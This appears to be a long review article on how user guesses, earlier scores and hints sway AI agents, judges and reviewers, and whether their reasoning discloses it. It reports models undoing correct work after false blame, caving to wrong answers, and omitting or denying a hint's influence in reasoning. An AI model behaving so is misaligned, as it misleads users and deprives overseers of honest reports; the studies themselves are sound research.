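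Zhang and colleagues got the idea for this test from a real user's diagnosis. The user reported that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, averaged a score over too many categories whenever the selection included category 0. According to Zhang and colleagues, the program was ignoring the selection entirely. The agent accepted the user's diagnosis and wrote a special case for category 0, which didn't fix the bug.

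### When the agent can't check

Sometimes an agent can't access the facts that would settle a diagnosis. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models on tasks in which the agent's work was correct but someone blamed it for a later fault. In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate for an error on a website. The files showed why the certificate was there, but only the provider's dashboard could prove that it wasn't the cause. The right response was to leave the certificate in place and ask for the missing evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognized that no replacement existed and that removing it would take down the secure site.

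Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2 per cent. Shapira and colleagues found the opposite order for the two Claude models on factual questions, where Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions far more often than Opus 5. A model's resistance to wrong answers on factual questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats a wrong diagnosis during a task. In more than half of the runs where Opus 5 did damage, it first cited the evidence that its work was correct.

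Mao and colleagues then added a rule that the agent must point to new evidence in its files before it undoes verified work. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 42 to 13 per cent. But every accusation in the test was false, so a rule against acting on accusations could only help. If the certificate had been faulty and the proof had been on the provider's dashboard, the rule would have kept the agent from fixing it.

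### A diagnosis worth following

A good diagnosis can help an agent a lot. Smytzek and colleagues built a program that runs a project's tests and lists, in order, the conditions and values that occur in failing runs but not in passing ones. They added this list to the bug reports for five repair agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents fixed 70.9 per cent of the bugs, up from 48.5 per cent. An agent that learned to distrust all diagnoses would miss gains of this size.

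Smytzek and colleagues also gave two of the agents, running on Qwen3.5, the diagnosis of a different bug in the same project. One agent fixed 119 bugs, compared with an average of 118 without a diagnosis, and the other fixed 54, compared with 52. The unrelated diagnosis did no detectable harm, presumably because nothing in it matched the reported problem. The suggestions in *XYEval* were harmful because a model had tailored them to the task. Users' mistakes probably fall between these two cases, since users know their own problem but guess without seeing the correct solution.

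The content of the diagnosis also mattered. When Smytzek and colleagues reduced it to a list of code locations, the two agents kept only about a tenth of the gain. A user who says "I think the problem is in this file" is giving this weaker kind of diagnosis. If the user also describes what they observed, the agent has something to check, and the observation remains useful even if the user's conclusion is wrong.

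*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) presents an agent that treats a user's guess as one possible cause among several and looks for a question whose answer would distinguish between them. If a user blames the pressure switch for a water pump that sometimes fails to start, the agent can ask whether the motor hums or is silent when this happens. A hum means that power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch and in favor of a worn-out starting capacitor, though it isn't proof.

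## An earlier verdict shown to a reviewing model

A reviewing model judges finished work, such as an essay, a label or a piece of code, and the draft it is given is often an earlier verdict on the same work. An agent that acts on a wrong diagnosis can see its fix fail, but a reviewing model gets no such feedback.

People get a second review because two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in five. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of faults. Suppose instead that the second reviewer sees the first verdict, copies it half the time and judges independently otherwise. When the first misses a fault, the second also misses it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so they both miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent of faults. The second reviewer still catches four faults in five, so testing that reviewer alone would not reveal that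 the pair misses more.

Human experts have the same problem. In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and most centres send only disagreements to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7 per cent of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. The study did not randomly assign centres to show or hide the decision, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Second readers who can't see the first decision can also find cancers the first reader missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 screens. Second readers, who couldn't see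 those decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers.

### A random score below the pass mark

Many companies have a model score a text, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and then score it again. The earlier score often stays in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Another model had written the texts, a mix of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, to be competent but not exceptional.

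Each model scored each text under three conditions. The control prompt had no history, the second prompt had a note that the text was a revision, and the third had a note with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4, because a text that had passed would not come back. With 100 runs per combination at each of four levels of randomness, the experiment made 192,000 calls. The table compares the third prompt with the control:

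| Model | Shift in average score | Change in share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Chance could explain the changes in the last column for the two bottom models. Claude's shift varied a lot between texts, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.14 to −0.25. None of the eight was a leading model when the paper appeared. The results don't show a simple effect of size, since the smallest of the three Llama models shifted the most.

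A shift in score matters most when a text is close to the pass mark. Gemma's average fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.25 for Llama-3.2-3B, but Gemma's share of passes fell by more. In a real revision loop the effect could compound, because a text that has failed once becomes less likely to pass the next time, and a second failure adds another low score to the prompt.

It was partly reasonable for the models to use the scores, because nobody told them that the scores were random, and a genuine low score is evidence of a weak text. But the note described the text as a revision, so the score applied to an earlier version. A company that pays for a fresh judgment also doesn't want the earlier one factored into it.

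### Whether the value of the score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the size of the earlier score matters, using GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing. The model's average score was 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. With an earlier score, the probability that the model's score began with a 5 fell from 93 per cent to almost zero, and the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100 per cent. These probabilities were nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. If the model had been adjusting its score toward the earlier one, a 1.0 should have lowered the model's score more than a 3.9 did.

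The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern, because a failing score had about the same effect whatever its value. Claude's T-shirt prices responded to high suggestions in much the same way. In such cases the weight on the draft is misleading, because it changes with the earlier score even when the model's answer doesn't. If GPT-4.1 gave 4.36 after every earlier score, its weight would be 0.16 for a score of 1.0 and 0.58 for a score of 3.9.

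The threshold pattern does not always hold, even for GPT-4.1. On a summary used to test remedies, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. A straight line fitted to those results gives a new score of 3.42 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.20 after a 3.9, compared with 4.25 without a note. On this summary, then, the value of the earlier score mattered a great deal, and a score just below the pass mark barely lowered the new one. Of three Llama models tested on the creative text, only the smallest showed a faint version of the threshold.

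The design also can't show how much of the shift the score itself caused. The note with the score included an attempt number from 1 to 4 and was laid out differently from the simple revision note. "Attempt: 4" might lower the new score on its own, since it suggests three earlier failures. To isolate the score's effect, the researchers would need the same note with the score masked, like the control in the follow-up to the slot-machine experiment. And because all the earlier scores were failing, the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise the next one.

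### Wrong labels in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns. People had labeled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. A small model, Llama-3-8B, had labeled 222 of them wrongly and the other 219 correctly.

GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 wrongly labeled messages again. It corrected 21.6 per cent of them when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3 per cent when the prompt included the wrong one. For the other 219 messages, the researchers added a random wrong label to the prompt. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly without a label, it changed 17 (10.2 per cent) to the wrong label it was shown. The first result is closer to practice, because a real system would have shown the correct label for those 219 messages.

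Without any label, GPT-4.1 correctly judged 48 of the first group and 167 of the second, or 49 per cent of the whole set. This was no better than the model it was checking. A second opinion of this quality is useful mainly where it differs from the first, and showing the label removed about half of the useful differences.

The researchers tried two added instructions. One told GPT-4.1 to analyze the message step by step, and the other warned it to disregard earlier verdicts.

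| Instruction | Wrong labels corrected, hidden → shown | Accuracy on the other 219, no label → wrong label | Correct judgments that flipped to the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step by step | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 4.3% |

The warning clearly reduced the influence of the earlier verdict here but did not remove it. It did not help on the summary with numerical scores, where the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 with no instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. With the warning, the effect no longer depended on the value of the earlier score, but any failing score still lowered the text's score by almost half a point.

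The warning also raised the control score from 4.25 to 4.50, so the average with an earlier score shown rose from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark. A team that tested the warning without running a new control would conclude that the warning had worked.

### Hits and false alarms

An earlier verdict can harm a reviewer in two ways. It can make the reviewer worse at telling faulty work from sound work, or it can leave that ability intact and make the reviewer more or less ready to raise an alarm. Accuracy mixes the two. To separate them, researchers count hits (the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags) and false alarms (the share of sound items that it flags). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

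d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 for a reviewer that flags faulty and sound work equally often. The criterion, c, measures the reviewer's readiness to flag work, with lower values meaning greater readiness.

In June 2026, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, applied this distinction to models that look for security flaws. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. The code stayed the same while the researchers varied the stated author, the framing of the task, or the reported result of an earlier automated analysis. These are the results for two of the models when the prompt said that the analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, with d′ and c calculated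 from the hits and false alarms:

| Model | Earlier verdict | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Safe | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | None | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 | Vulnerable | 69.2% | 67.6% | 0.05 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safe | 61.2% | 51.3% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
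| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vulnerable | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.26 | −1.11 |

The verdict "vulnerable" greatly increased Claude's hits, but its false alarms rose by even more, and its discrimination hardly changed. The same was true of cues about the author and the framing of the task. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra percentage point of hits came with about one extra point of false alarms. Framing changed the hit rate most, by an average of 33 per cent of its neutral level, compared with 24 per cent for an earlier finding and 18 per cent for the author.

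Not every model moved toward the earlier verdict. When the prompt said that code had been marked vulnerable, GPT 5.2's hit rate fell from 90 to 81 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 86 to 78 per cent. It flagged code less often, but was again no better or worse at telling vulnerable code from code that was not vulnerable.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that such cues change how readily a model flags code, not how well it tells vulnerable code from repaired code. The numbers support this, but the design made any other result unlikely. Every function in a condition came with the same verdict, so the verdict gave no information about which functions were vulnerable. A rational reviewer who gave it any weight would also have flagged more code of both kinds. The models also had little ability to lose, because each repaired function differed from its vulnerable version by only a few lines.

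The models' explanations provide better evidence that the models have a fault. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt attributed them to a senior security engineer. It identified the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more and gave a wrong reason for the other five. The attribution changed its verdict but didn't help it find the flaw in most of them.

Reviewers that are good at telling correct work from mistaken work can also change only in how readily they report a mistake. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, with the evidence of any mistake always in the prompt. Some recommendations came with a record of the checks that the recommending model had supposedly made. More detailed records made the reviewers readier to report mistakes. False alarms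 rose from 39 to 60 per cent and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while hits stayed at 99 to 100 per cent and d′ rose slightly from 2.42 to 2.68.

Part of this effect came from how the prompt presented the evidence. In about 60 per cent of the false alarms, the models' answers included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. Labeling the reviews removed that objection and many of the false alarms. The effect was concentrated in three open models. Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by 8 and 11 percentage points.

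Other prompt changes also seem to affect mainly readiness. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to alter a model's bias shifted its criterion in all 14 comparisons where neither condition was near a limit, but shifted its discrimination in only 3.

### A tool's claims about specific lines

A tool's output can also include claims about particular lines of code, which a reviewer can check, unlike a bare verdict of "safe". In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested such claims. They built a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, such as reading from a list, it records which safety checks protect the operation and which are missing.

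The models received either true or false notes about the same operations. The false notes were either false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, or false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it contained. A model could refute either kind by reading the function.

The model deepseek-chat detected 75 per cent of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64 per cent with false assurances. It wrongly flagged 33 per cent of the repaired functions with true notes but only 21 per cent with false alarms, apparently because the false alarms led it to look for the supposedly missing check, which it found.

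A greater willingness to accept the tool's view would not fully explain this result, because false warnings should then have raised the number of flags as much as false assurances lowered it. The effect on the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from sound code depends on which notes a real tool gets wrong. If a tool described sound code correctly but said that missing checks were present in vulnerable code, the model's hits would fall from 75 to 64 per cent while its false alarms stayed at 33 per cent. Its d′, which measures that ability, would drop from about 1.11 to 0.80.

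Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models, with a hypothesis they had fixed in advance. On average, false assurances again moved verdicts toward the tool's claim more than false alarms did, this time by 16 points. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested. Both kinds of note had almost no effect on Kimi K2.6, but it flagged nearly all code anyway.

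The models seem to accept assurances because they don't check them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When asked in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79 per cent of the false claims in the alarms and 76 per cent of those in the assurances. The model has more reason to look for something when told it is missing than when told it is present. Lookup tools also strongly influenced answers to factual questions, but there the model had no code to check the result against.

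The response format may explain part of the difference between the two code experiments. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words and told the models to give no other reasoning. Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning with line numbers, which gave the models a chance to notice that an alarm was false.

### Checking before judging

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The most promising instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify and raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 per cent. But on new functions, the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. When the tool's notes were true, removing all assurances lowered detection by 10 points, so accurate assurances were useful.

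Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. That call compared each claim with the code, and the reviewing call then received the notes with a list of the claims found to be contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent and did no harm when the notes were true. For Qwen-Plus, the gain was only 6 points and could have been due to chance. Having the model give its own verdict before it saw the notes helped little against false assurances.

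Hiding the earlier verdict removes its direct influence, but it doesn't make two reviews independent if the same model writes both. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the work, were not significantly better than reviews in the original session. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the work together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than two different models.

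## Whether the model says that the draft moved it

The manager who averaged McKinsey's price with Claude's gave McKinsey too much weight, because Claude's price already reflected McKinsey's. The manager could correct for this if Claude also stated the $64 price it would have suggested on its own. Many models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, so a reader might hope to find the draft's influence there.

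### Counting mentions of a hint

Researchers test this with a hint, which is a draft that names one answer to a multiple-choice question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that names a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
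4. Count how many of those have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. Here is an invented example with six questions:

| Question | Answer without the hint | Hinted answer | Answer with the hint | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D | D | Yes |
| 2 | A | C | C | No |
| 3 | C | A | C | Yes |
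| 4 | D | B | B | No |
| 5 | A | B | C | No |
| 6 | B | A | A | No |

The model switched to the hinted option on questions 1, 2, 4 and 6 and mentioned the hint on one of them, so its disclosure rate is 25 per cent. Questions 3 and 5 don't count because the model kept its answer on the first and switched to a different option on the second. Including questions 3 and 5 would give 2/6, or 33 per cent, which measures how often the model mentions hints, whether or not they affect its answer.

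A user may care more about how often a hint changes an answer without the model disclosing it, which happened on three of the six questions. A model with a low disclosure rate can still do well on this measure if hints rarely change its answers.

### From 25 per cent to 90 per cent

Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers to the example questions in a pattern. The models followed these cues on a set of hard reasoning tasks but didn't mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left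 out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

In March 2026, Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. Disclosure rates averaged 69.7 per cent and ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, so the results don't show that models became more open in a year. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model.

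The definition of disclosure matters as much as the choice of model. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Young reports a disclosure rate of 97.3 per cent with a method that mainly searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor believes". The rate was 53.9 per cent when a judge model decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A user who wants to correct for a draft needs to know whether the model relied on it, and a mention alone doesn't show that.

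By the judge's standard, the models disclosed the hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Disclosure rates were lowest for the two types of hint most like ordinary drafts, an expert's opinion and an earlier answer.

In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, which tested 15 open-weight models, including larger and newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and then asked them a contested question. They counted a disclosure only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

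All 15 models disclosed a preference's influence less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Disclosure was also less frequent when the models had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. An agent may therefore be less likely to say that a user's tentative diagnosis influenced its answer if it finds the diagnosis in an old email than if it reads it in the request.

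Coincidence may explain part of these gaps. Gema and colleagues kept only runs in which the model took a side when the cue was present and took no firm side without it. Each preference had two opposite sides, so a model that took a side for some other reason could match the cue by chance and have no influence to disclose. Chance matches would make up a larger share of the matches where the cue had less effect. Answers matched the cue in 43 per cent of runs when a tool returned raw material, compared with 58 per cent when a summary was in the user's message.

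These two experiments could use the full reasoning because the models were open. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of their reasoning, which could leave out a mention of the draft that appears in the full reasoning.

### Three ways to account for a moved answer

In the website example, the model answered ten days on its own and seven after the user guessed four. Its written reasoning could account for the seven in three ways:

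- It cites the draft: "You expect four days and you know the site, so I've lowered my estimate."
- It builds a fresh justification: "The shop is small and most hosts have a migration tool, so seven days should be enough." The model had the same facts in the control run and still said ten.
- It leaves no trace. The reasoning lists the same steps as in the control run, and only the final number is lower.

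The user can correct for the draft's influence only if the model's answer mentions it and also gives the original estimate. Claude gave a new argument for a $160 T-shirt, and a reader would need the earlier answer to see that the argument was new.

Using the same data, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 answers that matched a wrong hint, such words appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. Agents in customer service similarly noticed a flaw in the customer's idea but didn't tell the customer.

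The search can't separate fresh justifications from cases without a trace, since neither contains the keywords. It probably also overcounts mentions in the reasoning, because some keywords, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", are common in long passages unrelated to a hint.

### Reasoning and answers scored separately

In *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues looked for the influence in the content of the reasoning as well as in explicit mentions. They tested five multimodal models, which can reason about images. The models read clocks, answered yes-or-no questions about pathology images, solved math problems with figures, and answered questions about photographs that invite stereotypes. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then had a user assert a wrong answer.

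A panel of judge models compared each response with the model's original one and gave two verdicts. The reasoning had given in if it treated the user's claim as a reason to change course instead of checking it against the image. The answer had given in if it matched the user's. These are the results when the claim came with the question:

| Model | Neither gave in | Only the answer gave in | Only the reasoning gave in | Both gave in |
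|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 53.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.6% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 58.8% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 62.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% |

In the remaining 1.5 to 2.7 per cent of runs, the model gave some other wrong answer. When a model adopted the user's answer, it had almost always accepted that answer in its reasoning too. The exceptions made up about 3 per cent of such runs for Gemini (0.5 out of 16.1 per cent of all runs) and under 1 per cent for the other models.

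This seems to conflict with the low disclosure rates, but the judges also counted new justifications. On the clock task, 86 to 100 per cent of the reasoning that shifted towards the user's answer first did so when describing the image. The models reported a reading closer to the user's time, as if they had looked again and seen something different. On the stereotype questions, most of the reasoning that shifted first did so by citing the user's belief. These shares are rough because annotators agreed much less on where the reasoning first shifted than on whether it did.

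The judges also saw the final answer when they scored the reasoning. If a model had adopted the user's answer, this may have made them more likely to find fault with its reasoning, so cases without a trace may be more common than the table suggests. Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by having one judge read only the reasoning and another only the answer.

The models gave the user's wrong answer most often when the user stated it flatly, in 57.9 per cent of runs on average. Most models gave it least often when the user expressed strong confidence. GPT-5.4-Mini gave it in 79 per cent of runs after a flat statement and 18 per cent after a confident one. When the user made the claim after the model had answered, Claude's average rate rose from 40 to 51 per cent, while Grok's fell from 37 to 11.

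Islam and colleagues then tested whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written in the control run, and had it write only the final answer. The user's claim stayed in the prompt. On the math problems, 79.2 per cent of the answers became correct again, so most of the claim's influence had passed through the written reasoning. On the pathology questions, only 31.4 per cent did, so the claim could still determine the answer even when the reasoning was correct.

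### Silence without concealment

A model may fail to mention a hint because it has no access to what influenced its answer, not because it is concealing the influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a short text can't record everything in a computation spread across a large network. On this view, an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

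To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question from three small models and estimated the probability that at least one of several hint-following responses would mention the hint. With a professor's hint and 16 responses, the probability was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. Extra responses hardly raised this probability for hints in metadata or visual marks.

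The high figure for Gemma is less reassuring for someone who reads only one response. If a model mentions the hint in 13 per cent of its responses, the probability of at least one mention in 16 independent responses is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 per cent. But a user who reads one of those responses has an 87 per cent chance of seeing no mention.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it, which fits the math problems in *Talked Out of the Truth*. This means a new justification can be how the draft changed the answer, even as it hides the draft's influence.

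*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) takes the opposite view and calls the omissions deliberate. In a test of 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 20.7 per cent of responses mentioned the hint, but when Mehta asked afterwards, the models said they had noticed it in 99.4 per cent of cases. However, the hint was still in the conversation, so they could have found it by reading the question again. The 20.7 per cent is also a share of all responses, including those in which the hint changed nothing. In one of these, Claude correctly said that GDP stands for gross domestic product and ignored a tag marking another answer as verified, so it had no influence to disclose.

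Asking models whether a hint had influenced them was less useful than asking whether they had noticed it. Models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 runs, and Mehta records that they responded with a denial when asked in 317 of these. Nearly all the models said they had noticed the hints, so they were presumably denying that the hints had affected them.

The remedy depends on whether Claude hid McKinsey's influence or had no access to it, though the manager's average is wrong either way. If models have access to what moved them, telling them to report it should work. When Mehta told models to check for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that had none. In a related test, they also followed real hints more often, 53.2 per cent of the time instead of 29.5, though the questions were not matched between conditions. Kraishan's instruction to restate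 the numbers in a prompt reduced anchoring overall but increased it in DeepSeek-V3. Gema and colleagues' instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed because the models became less open about the user's messages.

### What the reasoning can establish

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model has to work something out to use a draft. The research group METR showed this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which used math problems that the models could not solve without a clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three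 in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

A second model read the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue. It identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs without one. But a correct answer to a problem far beyond the model looks suspicious if no derivation leads to it. The influence of a user's "about four days, I think" would probably be harder to detect, because an estimate of seven days needs no derivation and is plausible with or without the user's guess.

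Gema and colleagues' results are closer to that situation. They had GPT-5.6 Luna score how far each answer seemed tailored to a preference. It scored an answer that followed the cue above one from the comparison group about 71 to 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Showing it the reasoning as well as the question and answer raised this by at most 2 percentage points, with no clear gain when the preference came from a tool.

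Reasoning that cites a draft shows that the model processed it, and may show the user which step to check. It doesn't show how much the draft changed the answer, and the false reports in Mehta's test mean that the citation itself can be wrong. The draft may also have influenced the answer without being mentioned, so a user needs control answers to measure its effect.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to influences that nobody planted. Its program proposes features that might affect a model's decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, then tests whether each one changes the outcomes. It flags features that change the outcomes but are not cited as a justification in the model's reasoning. Across seven models, it found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that the researchers had not specified in advance.

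## Using drafts to steer and to test a model

A user who has a guess and wants a model's opinion can combine the two in three ways. In the website example, the user can put "about four days, I think" in the request, mention the four days after the model has estimated ten, or keep the guess out of the conversation and work out a compromise by hand. The last option takes the most effort, but it lets the user choose how much weight to give the guess, without relying on the model to disclose the weight it used.

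### Whether to show the draft

Forecasting is a good place to compare these procedures because the answers can eventually be checked against what happened. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the probability of 31 events in a public forecasting tournament. They then told each model the median human forecast and let it revise. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

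Seeing the median human forecast improved GPT-4's average score from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15 (lower is better). Simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median gave better scores, 0.13 and 0.14, even though the models appropriately made larger changes when their first forecasts were further from the median. The evidence is modest, since the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance and they treated three runs of the same question as separate cases in their significance test.

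Averaging does well because the squared error of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. Suppose an event happens after a model gave it 80 per cent and the crowd 60. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.10, but the average forecast of 70 per cent has a squared error of 0.09. The further apart the forecasts are, the larger this reduction. A model that has seen the crowd's forecast has already moved toward it, so averaging the two afterwards reduces the error less.

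Later tests used prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, had GPT-5.1 predict whether companies would mention certain words in calls with investors. They gave it the market price either as one more fact or as a starting estimate that it should update. In Tao, Li and Fan's *ForecastGym* (2026), the models never saw the price, and the researchers blended it in afterwards. The Brier scores were:

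| Model and questions | Model alone | Model shown the draft | Draft alone | Combined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tournament | 0.17 | 0.14 | – | 0.13 |
| Claude 2, tournament | 0.22 | 0.15 | – | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1, investor calls | 0.199 | 0.167 as a fact, 0.147 as a starting estimate | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Best model, news and other events | 0.217 | – | 0.176 | 0.179 or 0.189 |

In both market experiments, the draft alone beat the model, even where the model had seen the draft. The combination that scored 0.139 weighted the market at 70 per cent and GPT-5.1's updated forecast at 30 per cent. It beat the market by only 0.001, and it doesn't test full separation of the forecast from the market price, because the updated forecast already reflected that price.

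ForecastBench, a benchmark that adds new questions every two weeks, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, some of the models it tests receive the market forecast, which serves as a draft, and others don't. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared runs of the same models on the same questions with and without the market forecast. On an index where always saying 50 per cent earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100, the models scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the market forecast unchanged would have earned 70.9. The draft made the models' answers much better, but a user would still have done better to keep the draft than to use those answers.

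Combining two forecasts works best when each contains information that the other lacks. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) fitted the best weights for combining their system's forecasts with the market price. On heavily traded markets, where the price was more accurate than the system, the best mix still gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. On another set of questions, where the system was more accurate, adding the price didn't help.

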